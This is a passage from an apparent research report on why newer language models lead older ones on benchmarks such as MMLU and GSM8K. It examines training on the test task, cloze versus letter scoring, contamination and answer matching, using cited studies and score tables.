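A classifier trained to predict whether a model was older or newer from its compute and accuracy was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the older models had practised on 64,000 examples, the classifier did little better than chance, at 52.2% on MMLU and 52.5% on GSM8K.

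These two checks show that practice is enough to produce a lead of the observed size, but not that the newer models got their lead this way, since better data of a more general kind could have produced the same scores. The main experiment is better evidence on that point, because the newer models didn't stay ahead after all the models had practised. They should have stayed ahead if they had known more about the subjects.

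### Rankings, chat models and harder benchmarks

Practice changed the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that on GSM8K the average model moved 7.7 places in the ranking of 56 models, and one moved 21. On MMLU the average move was 4.8 places and the largest was 16.

Three model families show why it matters to give models equal practice before comparing them. Pythia was trained on a curated collection of texts that probably contained few exam-like questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, which contain more of them, and Qwen 1.5 had instruction data mixed into its pretraining. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 scored highest at any given level of compute, while every Pythia model scored at chance, so larger Pythia models appeared no better than smaller ones. After practice, all three families followed nearly the same curve of score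 against compute. A forecaster using the original scores would have wrongly concluded that the Qwen team had a much better recipe and that scale had no effect in Pythia.

Assistants show the same pattern as base models. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, newer ones led older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K at equal compute, and equal practice cut those leads to 0.1 and 2.7 points. Assistants from early 2023 had probably not had much practice already, because developers at the time tuned them mainly to produce replies that people liked. Meta's report on Llama 2, for example, gave no benchmark scores for the chat versions.

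The results are less uniform on five harder benchmarks that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, adopted for its public leaderboard in June 2024. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MuSR and BBH test reasoning, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a competition mathematics dataset.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice (points) | Lead as a share of the range from worst to best model | Size of gap after practice (points) |
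|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 25.0% | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 13.7% | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 14.5% | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 12.1% | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 9.7% | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 1.3 |

Practice on the same data as before removed the gap between older and newer models on the new benchmarks GPQA and MuSR, which Hugging Face had chosen partly because models were unlikely to have seen their questions. This suggests that the newer models' lead there came from practice with the type of task, not from contamination.

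On MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, the remaining gaps were statistically significant. They may reflect real progress, or the practice questions may have matched these benchmarks poorly. Most practice questions had four options, labeled A to D, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten, labeled A to J. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, newer models led by 4.9 points before practice and by 1.6 points after it, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. Practice therefore removed about two thirds of the lead with four options, but only one third with ten. They suggest a similar mismatch for MATH Level 5, whose problems contain far more typeset equations than the practice data, but they did not test this.

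### How task practice enters pretraining

None of the 56 models was supposed to have been fine-tuned, so the newer ones must have had their practice during pretraining. In the technical reports, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found three ways this happened. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data to the pretraining text. Stability AI rewrote some of the data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of texts by training trial models on different mixtures and comparing the models' benchmark scores.

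In the last case nobody adds any exam questions. But if a certain kind of web page raises benchmark scores, the developer will include more of it, whatever the reason it works. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study carried out at Apple, shows how strong this effect can be when a developer pursues it directly. The method has three steps:

1. A program converts more than 14,000 benchmark training questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that it can measure how similar any two are.
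2. Each question ranks all the documents by similarity, and a document's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
3. A fast classifier learns to predict which documents score in the top tenth, and then filters the full collection of trillions of tokens, keeping the best 10%.

The researchers trained over 500 models on the resulting datasets. Models trained on text matched to ten common benchmarks reached the same average score on them as models trained on leading datasets, with 35% to 55% of the compute. They needed about a fifth of the compute required with unfiltered web text. One of the leading datasets was developed through repeated trials against benchmarks, so models trained on it had also benefited from some indirect targeting.

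Matching the text to one benchmark at a time had even larger effects. All the models in this table have 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens from the same web collection:

| Text selected to match | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 50.8% | 25.3% |
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 61.5% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9% | 59.9% | 40.4% |

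With the same compute, a model could score close to chance on MMLU or more than twice that, depending only on which web pages its developer selected. Leaked test questions don't explain the difference. When the researchers matched the text to the benchmarks' test questions instead of their training questions, the average score was almost identical (62.4% against 62.3%), and removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

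Learning the answer format can't be the whole explanation either. TriviaQA asks for a written answer to a trivia question rather than a choice of letter, and scores on it still ranged from 15.6% to 48.8%. The selected pages must have contained more of the relevant facts, so much of the improvement is a gain in knowledge, but a narrow one. In larger runs, models trained on data matched to the ten benchmarks scored 66.5% on those ten, compared with 64.8% for models trained on the best-known comparison dataset. On other benchmarks they scored lower, at 44.2% compared with 46.3%. A forecaster who treats the ten scores as a measure of general ability would therefore overestimate progress even after removing every effect of format.

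### What has to be true for practice to be the cause

A gap that disappears after practice doesn't by itself prove that practice caused it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out the assumptions they need. They suppose that a model's release period (N) influences its compute (C), how much it trained on the test task (T), and its accuracy (A) through any other improvements. Compute can also influence T, because a larger body of text probably contains more exam-like material. Without the random errors, their equations are:

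T = f(C) + φN

A = g(C) + ψN + γT

Here f and g are curves that depend only on compute. φ is the additional task training that newer models received, γ is the accuracy gained from each unit of it, and ψ is the advantage newer models have for all other reasons. Nobody can observe T directly. But if practice brings every model to the same level t, the second equation becomes:

A after practice = g(C) + ψN + γt

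Since γt is now the same for every model, any gap that remains between newer and older models of equal compute must be ψ. Subtracting this equation from the one before it gives the change caused by practice:

A before − A after = γ(T − t) = γf(C) + γφN − γt

The term with ψ has dropped out, so the difference between newer and older models in this quantity is γφ, the part of the lead that comes from task training. The estimates, in points and with standard errors in brackets, are:

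| Source of the newer models' lead | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test task (γφ) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Everything else (ψ) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The estimates for "everything else" (ψ) are close to zero but uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals, which extend about two standard errors in each direction, run from about −2 to 1.4 points on MMLU and from about −6 to 6 on GSM8K. Better models could therefore account for up to a third of the 19-point lead on GSM8K, and up to about a fifth of the lead on MMLU, without this analysis detecting it.

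The calculation also assumes that the practice was long enough to bring all models to the same level. If it wasn't, the newer models would have kept some of their head start, making the remaining gap too large and the case for practice look weaker than it is. The calculation further assumes that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. The classifier that couldn't distinguish practised older models from newer ones is evidence for that, although it only considered compute and accuracy. Finally, the equations simplify by assuming that a given amount of practice adds the same number of points to every model.

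### Practice can teach more than the format

In the equations, T includes both the format and the subject knowledge a model learns from task data, so the 7 and 19 points are upper limits on what learning the format alone contributed.

On MMLU the limit is probably close to the truth. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that MMLU's practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, whereas the benchmark tests knowledge of many subjects. This mismatch, which they see as a flaw, helps separate format from knowledge, since a model can't learn much law or anatomy from questions about short passages. When older models gain ten points or more from such questions, most of the gain must come from getting better at answering multiple-choice questions. The same practice set also closed the gap on ARC-Challenge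 and HellaSwag when the models answered by letter.

GSM8K questions, by contrast, have no answer options, so there is no symbol binding to learn. The practice data contains about 70 solved problems for every problem in the benchmark. A model can learn from those solutions how to lay out an answer so that an extractor can find it, but also how to break a word problem into steps and which calculations to do. The practice could therefore make an older model better at school mathematics. If so, part of the newer models' 19-point lead came from a real skill, and the lead disappeared because the older models learned it too.

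A forecaster who used equal practice as the control would calculate a format share of about 100% on both benchmarks. That is a reasonable estimate for MMLU, but the true share for GSM8K could be much lower, and fine-tuning on solved problems can't show how much lower. Practice through reinforcement learning, which needs far fewer solved examples, is one way to narrow the range.

For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. If a skill takes only 200 million tokens to teach, any developer can add it to any model at little cost, and a company that adds it hasn't found a better way to train models in general. A model also gains the skill only once, as with symbol binding.

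### Equal compute is not total progress

The 7 and 19 points are differences between models that used the same amount of training compute. Most people use "AI progress" to mean the difference between one year's best models and the next year's, which usually differ in compute as well. Practice did not weaken the effect of compute. After practice, the fitted curve explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%, and the models with the most compute were still far ahead. In the invented example above, a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points to either an older or a newer model, whatever the value of θ.

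The finding is that among open base models from 2021 to mid-2024, the apparent improvement in how well developers used each FLOP came mostly from training on the test task. This also affects estimates of the rate of progress per unit of compute. The finding doesn't show that practice was the only reason scores rose. The sample contains no reasoning models and nothing above 70 billion parameters, so the result can't be applied directly to 2026 models.

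Comparing accuracy at equal compute also misses some real improvements. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which was trained with similar compute. The regression shows no progress between them, even though the smaller model has about a ninth of the parameters and is much cheaper to run and adapt.

### Do different benchmarks agree after practice?

If unequal practice distorts scores, different benchmarks should rank models differently, because a model may have practised for one test and not another. Equal practice should make the rankings more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings before and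 after.

They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both benchmarks put the same model ahead:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

τ is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Before practice the average τ was 0.52, meaning two benchmarks agreed on the order of roughly 76% of pairs of models. After practice it was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and it rose most for benchmarks that had looked like outliers. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, had an average τ with the others of only 0.23 before practice and 0.74 after.

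Zhang and colleagues also looked for a single underlying score per model that would explain its results on all 24 benchmarks. The best such score explained 70% of the variation before practice and 86% after, and it rose with pretraining compute. Many forecasters combine several benchmarks into one index and treat the differences between them as evidence of separate skills. Some of those differences seem to reflect only which tests a model had practised for.

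Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and online discussions from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. This test has no questions and therefore no answer format. For base models, the ranking on text prediction before any practice agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that practice mainly revealed abilities the models already had, since there would be little reason for the rankings to match if fine-tuning had mainly added new ones. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

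There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test would rank the largest above the smallest, so some of the agreement comes from size alone. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and the method may work worst on these benchmarks. Rankings also don't measure how far apart the models are. Two benchmarks can rank the models identically while one shows twice as much progress as the other.

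### Choosing the practice and getting access to the models

Even when models practise equally, the choice of practice data can affect the results. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. That spread is almost as large as the gap between older and newer models on GSM8K. The comparison between older and newer models is more reliable than this suggests, because every model practised on the same data and had hundreds of times more of it than Wang and Heckel used. Still, a dataset can suit one model's style of reasoning better than another's. Many benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competition, also have no official training set.

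A standard round of practice could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 paper, treats developers as players in a game who choose how to tune their models for a leaderboard. It proves that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one could do better by switching. If the organisers tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. Secretly tuning for the test would then bring no lasting advantage.

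The greatest practical obstacle to this method is access to the models. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end chips, which a well-funded group can afford, but it also required the models' weights. Zhang and colleagues note that some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their commercial models. Many of the strongest models, which forecasters care about most, are commercial, so forecasters often can't use the method on them.

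## Asking the same questions in cloze and letter form

Giving models equal practice takes a lot of computing power and changes the models being compared. Changing the format of the questions instead takes less computing power and leaves the models alone. If newer models lead on questions answered by letter but not on the same questions in cloze form, greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed only about 400 hours of chip time to score their models on all the benchmarks, a twenty-fifth of what the fine-tuning took.

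### A lead that depends on the format

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this test on the same 56 base models, again comparing newer and older ones at equal compute. They first scored ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in cloze form, as testers usually did at the time, and newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. They then listed the four options with letters, as in MMLU, and asked the models for a letter. Newer models had a large and significant lead on the same questions in this form, about the size of their 7-point lead on MMLU.

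For MMLU they did the opposite, removing the list of options and scoring each option in cloze form. The newer models' lead then became small and statistically insignificant. They concluded that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because these models are better at answering multiple-choice questions.

Two versions of one model show the same pattern in more detail. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo-7B in early 2024 and OLMo-7B-0424 a few months later. Both have 7 billion parameters, and the second used about a fifth less training compute. The institute announced it under the title "A 24 point improvement on MMLU". Gu and colleagues scored both versions in both formats:

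| Benchmark | Letter: older → newer | Gain | Cloze: older → newer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.3 → 54.4 | 26.1 | 40.5 → 42.4 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.2 → 66.9 | 39.7 | 46.4 → 51.2 | 4.8 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 → 50.0 | 25.0 | 78.1 → 80.1 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 → 85.8 | 65.0 | 70.8 → 70.4 | −0.4 |

The older version scored near chance in letter form on all four benchmarks, although it answered many of the same questions correctly in cloze form. The developers had added instruction data to the newer version's pretraining text. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the newer version beat Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size, in letter form (85.8% to 83.2%) but lost to it in cloze form (70.4% to 75.8%). The newer version's training data probably included questions very similar to those in CommonsenseQA.

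### Why contamination is a weaker explanation

Newer models could also lead because they saw the benchmark's questions during training. Contamination and format acquisition predict different results when testers change the questions or the format:

| Why newer models lead | New questions, still answered by letter | Same questions, in cloze form |
|---|---|---|
| They memorised the questions | Lead shrinks | Lead remains |
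| They learned the answer format | Lead remains | Lead shrinks |
| They know more | Lead remains | Lead remains |

A model that has memorised an answer's wording doesn't need the options, so contamination should raise cloze scores too. But newer models had no significant lead in cloze form on any of the three benchmarks. Almost all 56 models came out after MMLU, so the older ones could also have been trained on its questions.

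A model could have memorised just the letter of each correct answer, which would help it only in the letter format. This is unlikely to explain much of the newer models' lead. Practice on questions from other benchmarks removed that lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and it couldn't have taught the older models which letters were correct on those benchmarks. HellaSwag was also normally a cloze benchmark, so copies with lettered answers were probably rare in training data.

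The other column of the table requires new questions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, built a replacement for MMLU from 2.7 million multiple-choice questions that they found on the web. They selected 20,000, kept half of them secret, and rewrote them in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reworded each question without changing its meaning.
2. The options went into a new order.
3. In about half of the questions, "None of the other choices" replaced one option, which was sometimes the correct one.

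Every one of the 50 models in their comparison scored lower on the new benchmark. GPT-4o fell from 88.0% to 73.4%, which might suggest that contamination had added almost 15 points to its MMLU score. But Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen harder questions, and the third step makes questions harder still. They also applied the steps one at a time to both benchmarks, which helps separate these causes:

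| Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 71.4% | 88.0% | 16.6 |
| MMLU, reworded and reordered | 67.3% | 85.0% | 17.7 |
| MMLU, after all three steps | 62.1% | 79.8% | 17.7 |
| New questions, before rewriting | 65.3% | 79.8% | 14.5 |
| New questions, reworded and reordered | 62.8% | 77.9% | 15.1 |
| New questions, after all three steps | 58.2% | 73.4% | 15.2 |

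Rewording and reordering lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and by 1.9 points on the new questions, where it had less memorized material to draw on. The 1.1-point difference is a rough estimate of how much it gained from memorizing MMLU's exact wording and order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives 1.6 points. Neither estimate includes gains from memorization that still helps after a question has been reworded.

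The last column matters more to a forecaster than the scores do, because contamination that raises both models' scores equally doesn't change the slope of a trend. GPT-4o led by 16.6 points on MMLU and 15.2 on the finished replacement, so 92% of its lead remained on new questions.

For some pairs of models, a lead on MMLU carried over less well to the new benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B led Llama 3 70B by 4.0 points on MMLU but trailed it by 0.2 on the new benchmark. One possible reason is contamination. Another is that Llama 3.1 reasoned before answering the MMLU questions, while Llama 3 did not.

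Zhao and colleagues also tested for memorised text directly by giving 40 models only the questions and checking whether they reproduced the original options. About a tenth of the models did so for 1% to 5% of the MMLU options, and the rest for less than 1%. This is clear evidence of contamination, but too little to explain a 7-point lead unless the models have memorised many answers that they don't reproduce.

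MMLU-CF also requires letter answers, so it can't distinguish knowledge from skill with the letter format. The cloze results can, and together the two studies suggest that the newer models lead mainly because they learned the format. However, Zhao and colleagues tested mostly assistants, including commercial ones, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran their cloze comparison on open base models.

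### Neither format suits every benchmark

All of this assumes that cloze scores are a fair measure of what a model knows. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two formats on 22 open models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
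| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% | 25% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | 25% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | 50% |

The first five benchmarks consist of questions. In the last three, the model completes a text by choosing what happens next in a scene, how to do a household task, or which of two names fits a gap. Lee and colleagues suggest that models do better in cloze form on these three because pretraining teaches them to predict how a text continues.

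The models scored 23.5 points lower in cloze form than in letter form on MMLU, but 36.4 points higher on HellaSwag. A forecaster can't treat either format as the true measure on every benchmark, because letter form would make the models look knowledgeable about science but bad at common sense, and cloze form would do the reverse.

These differences come partly from leaving out solved examples. On HellaSwag, the base model Qwen3-8B scored 29.2% in letter form with no examples and 84.5% with one. One example can't teach a model how everyday events unfold, so the 55-point gain must come almost entirely from showing it what kind of answer to give. Its cloze score barely moved, from 75.8% to 76.4%. With one example, the model scored higher in letter form than in cloze form, although HellaSwag had seemed to suit cloze.

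The same confusion can affect cloze scores. The cloze prompts for MMLU and CommonsenseQA contained only the question, without the word "Answer:". Adding one example to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's cloze score on CommonsenseQA from 31.1% to 70.8%. On MMLU, adding five examples raised its cloze score from 42.5% to 56.1%, while its letter score rose only from 76.0% to 78.6%. The average cloze score of 40.1% on MMLU therefore understates how well cloze scoring can work. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included 5 to 25 examples in their prompts, so their results don't have this weakness.

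Lee and colleagues also tested base models alongside the assistants made from them. The base version of Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, scored 25.2% on HellaSwag by letter, and the assistant scored 86.3%, again without examples. By cloze, they scored 81.0% and 80.7%. Someone who compared only the letter scores would see a 61-point gain in common sense that doesn't appear in the cloze scores. When both versions were given ten examples, the assistant's lead by letter fell to 12 points.

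### Could testers choose the format question by question?

Cloze can suit some questions in a benchmark and not others, so Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question. They first labeled questions by hand, choosing cloze only where an option could complete the question as a sentence. This lowered accuracy by an average of 17.0 points on OpenBookQA and 7.9 on MMLU, compared with using the better single format for the whole benchmark. Models can still do better answering by letter when a question looks to people like an unfinished sentence.

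A second classifier learned from the models' own results, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA. Lee and colleagues see this as evidence of hidden ability, but they list the position of the correct answer among the classifier's inputs, which may explain the gain more simply. If a model answers A to every lettered question, a classifier that knows when A is correct can choose the letter format for those questions and cloze for all the others.

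The reported scores fit this explanation closely. On PIQA, Llama 3.2 1B scored at chance in letter form and 76.7% in cloze form. If the classifier used the letter format for the half of the questions where A is correct, the model would get all of those right and 76.7% of the rest, for a total of 88.3%. The reported score is 88.4%. For HellaSwag, which has four options, the same calculation predicts 72.0%, and the reported score is 71.8%. These gains are therefore weak evidence that choosing a format for each question reveals more knowledge.

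### Questions that cloze scoring can't ask properly

One OpenBookQA question reads "Poison causes harm to which of the following?", and its options are a tree, a robot, a house and a car. In cloze form, the model isn't shown these options. A model that has learned what poison does might assign the most probability to "humans" or "fish", but its score depends on how it ranks the four options, which are all unlikely continuations. It could rank "a car" above "a tree" just because "a car" is a more common phrase.

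"None of the above" works worse in cloze form, because whether it is correct depends on the other options. For example, two questions might both ask "Which of these is a prime number?", one offering 4, 6, 9 and "none of the above", and the other offering 4, 6, 7 and "none of the above". The cloze prompt is identical for both, so the model must give "none of the above" the same probability each time. It gets both right only if that probability happens to be higher than the probabilities of 4, 6 and 9 but lower than that of 7. Better arithmetic doesn't help. About half of the questions in MMLU-CF contain an option of this kind, so testers couldn't sensibly convert the whole benchmark to cloze form.

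If a benchmark has many such questions, cloze scores will level off while models keep improving. Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when answering by letter and 69.0% in cloze form. Skill with letters can't explain the higher score, because a model that matches options to letters perfectly but knows no science would score only about 25%. Llama 3 70B would have to know about 92% of the answers to score 93.7% if it guessed at random on the rest. It may have used the options to rule out some answers, but cloze scoring clearly missed a lot of what it could do.

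*In Case You Missed It* (2024) argues on these grounds for showing models all the options, except in tasks that are really about continuing a text. On one benchmark it describes, recent models seemed to trail people by 40 points under the usual scoring but outperformed them when shown every option.

The choice of format matters when comparing generations of models. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used cloze scoring for ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. Meta, using the letter format, reported 67.6% and 78.6%. The newer model led by 0.8 points with cloze scoring and 11.0 with letters, but we can't tell from these four scores alone whether the letter format exaggerated the lead or cloze scoring understated it.

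The same doubt applies to the finding that newer models have no lead on MMLU in cloze form. Llama 2 13B outscores Llama 2 7B on MMLU by 9.6 points when answering by letter, but by only 3.2 points in cloze form. At that ratio, a real 7-point lead would shrink to about 2.3 points in cloze form, which a regression on 56 models could easily fail to detect.

Two other results make it less likely that cloze scoring hid a real lead. Equal practice removed the newer models' lead on MMLU with letter answers, so that result doesn't depend on cloze scoring. Newer models also had no significant lead on HellaSwag, where cloze scoring works well even for strong models (Llama 3 70B scored 89.5%). This is the best evidence in the cloze comparison, though HellaSwag tests common sense rather than academic knowledge.

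### Reporting the better of two scores

Gu and colleagues propose a standard, OLMES, in which testers run every model in both formats, with five solved examples, and report the higher score. This way, weak models get credit for knowledge they can't yet express by choosing a letter, and cloze scoring doesn't lower strong models' scores.

This is a sensible way to compare models at one moment, but it complicates trends. On MMLU, the rule selects the cloze score for 8 of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested and the letter score for the other 7. The table shows how it changes the apparent gain between three pairs of models:

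| Older → newer model | Gain by letter | Gain in cloze form | Gain in the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B → OLMo-7B-0424 | 26.1 | 1.9 | 13.9 |
| Falcon-7B → Llama 3 70B | 51.8 | 18.6 | 37.7 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 20.4 | 6.7 | 20.4 |

Between the two OLMo models, the reported score rises from 40.5% (cloze) to 54.4% (letter). The change of format accounts for 12.0 of the 13.9 points gained. This is still much less misleading than the 26.1-point gain in letter scores alone. The rule makes no difference for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, because both score higher in letter form.

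If testers score many models over time, the reported series bends when the format changes but doesn't jump, because the two scores are equal where they cross. Suppose cloze scores rise by 2 points a year, and letter scores, once they are higher, rise by 6. A straight line fitted to three years on each side of the crossing rises by 4 points a year. That line underestimates the next reported scores, which will rise by 6 points a year, but it is twice as steep as the cloze trend. A forecaster who sees only the reported scores might mistake the bend for an acceleration in AI progress.

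A smaller problem is that taking the higher of two scores rewards luck, especially when the scores are near chance. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the rule uses Pythia-1B's letter score because it was 0.2 points higher than its cloze score, although the model showed almost no ability to answer by letter on other benchmarks. These problems don't arise if testers publish both scores, as Gu and colleagues do, and forecasters fit a separate trend to each.

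### Dividing a gain between format and knowledge

With both scores for an older and a newer model, a forecaster can try to calculate how much of a gain came from format. Here are two invented models:

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| Cloze | 38% | 43% | 5 points |
| Letter minus cloze | −3 | 12 | 15 points |

The simplest method counts the 5-point cloze gain as knowledge and the other 15 points of the 20-point letter-form gain as format, so the format share is 15/20, or 75%. If the scores are first converted to log odds, the gains are 0.82 for letter form and 0.21 for cloze, and the format share is still about 75%.

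Both versions assume that a point means the same thing in either format. But if cloze scoring misses part of what strong models know, 5 cloze points may represent more knowledge than 5 letter points. One way to put the formats on a common scale is to ask how much training compute would usually produce each gain. Suppose that tenfold compute adds 10 points by letter but only 4 in cloze form:

letter gain: 20 / 10 = 2 tenfold steps

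cloze gain: 5 / 4 = 1.25 tenfold steps

format share: (2 − 1.25) / 2 = 37.5%

The four scores are the same, but format accounts for three quarters of the gain on the first scale and half that share on the second. Most of the gain on the second scale came from knowledge, which cloze scoring had made look small.

The compute scale can also mislead, because it needs a fair estimate of how much each format's score normally rises with compute, and larger models may be better at answering by letter. Suppose tenfold compute added 16 letter points because larger models had learned the format better. The letter gain would then equal 20/16, or 1.25 steps. The format share would be zero even though the newer model had become better at answering by letter, because the calculation would count that improvement as a normal effect of scale.

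Real models show how much this matters. Llama 3 8B gained 20.4 points over Llama 2 7B on MMLU by letter and 6.7 in cloze form, so the format share in points is 67%. The gains can also be measured against the difference between two sizes of the same model:

| Scale | Letter gain | Cloze gain | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20.4 | 6.7 | 67% |
| Steps from Llama 3 8B to 70B (13.2 by letter, 9.6 in cloze form) | 1.55 | 0.70 | 55% |
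| Steps from Llama 2 7B to 13B (9.6 by letter, 3.2 in cloze form) | 2.13 | 2.09 | 2% |

The last figure is probably far too low. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 7B scored 41.4% by letter and Llama 2 13B scored 62.4%, while their cloze scores differed by only 5 points. The larger model was evidently much better at using letters, so the step between the two already includes a lot of format learning. A better scale would use models that have all had the same practice, as in train-before-test. It would also use many models, because each step here depends on a single pair.

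The right scale depends on the forecast. Someone predicting MMLU scores needs the format share in points, the unit of the forecast. Estimating how efficiently developers use compute requires the second method, with slopes from models with equal practice. A format share quoted without its scale is ambiguous, and in the invented example the two shares differ by a factor of two.

### Which models testers can still re-score

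Switching formats is easy for a model with published weights. Biderman and colleagues did it for ARC and MMLU by changing two lines in the settings files of their testing program. All 56 models in the comparison of newer and older models have published weights, so anyone can rescore them in both formats to get a series covering more than three years.

Most commercial models can't be added to that series, because outsiders can't get the token probabilities that cloze scoring needs. Some services return probabilities for the few likeliest next tokens, but the answer option being scored may not be among them. Letter scores are much easier to get, since the tester can read the letter in the reply. Zhao and colleagues could therefore include GPT-4o and o1 in their contamination test, although nobody outside OpenAI can readily run the cloze test on those models.

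Withdrawn models are an even greater problem. Once a company stops offering a model whose weights it never published, outsiders can't test it in any format. The MMLU series from GPT-3 to o1 consists entirely of OpenAI models with private weights. A forecaster can estimate the format share in that series only by substituting open models with similar scores and release dates, and has to assume that the open models had about as much practice with the format as the OpenAI models did.

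Cloze scores are hard to interpret for reasoning models, even when the weights are open. A tester can calculate the scores, but the method takes the probability of each option immediately after the question, before the model has written any reasoning. A low score could mean that the model can't answer the question, or only that it needs to reason first.

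## Asking for the answer without showing the options

Cloze scoring hides the options from the model, but the tester still compares only those few phrases. A stricter test makes the model write its own answer, so it has to find a correct one among everything it could write. When choosing among options, a model only has to tell one correct answer from a few wrong ones, which it can do by ruling some out or by detecting that one looks different.

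One MMLU-Pro question asks for the change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume. Nine of the ten options end in "J/K", the unit of entropy, and the tenth, the official answer, is just 0. A model could pick the 0 as the odd one out without doing any physics. Gemma 3 27B used the options differently, calculating 2.88 J/K and then choosing the closest option, 3.2 J/K.

### Answer matching

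This example comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, who recommend grading free-text answers in four steps:

1. The tester keeps only questions that have a single correct answer even without their options.
2. The model sees the question alone and writes an answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, reads the question, the reference answer (the text of the correct option) and the response. It outputs 1 if the response matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
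4. The score is the share of 1s.

Their prompt requires a response to contain at least as much information as the reference, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1%. In the plant question, "CO2" would match "carbon dioxide", but "a gas in the air" would not. Deciding this takes no knowledge of biology. It is easier than judging an answer without a reference, which requires working out what is correct.

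### What the options reveal without the question

To measure how much the options give away, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without ever seeing the question. They then tested it on questions held back from training:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
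| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

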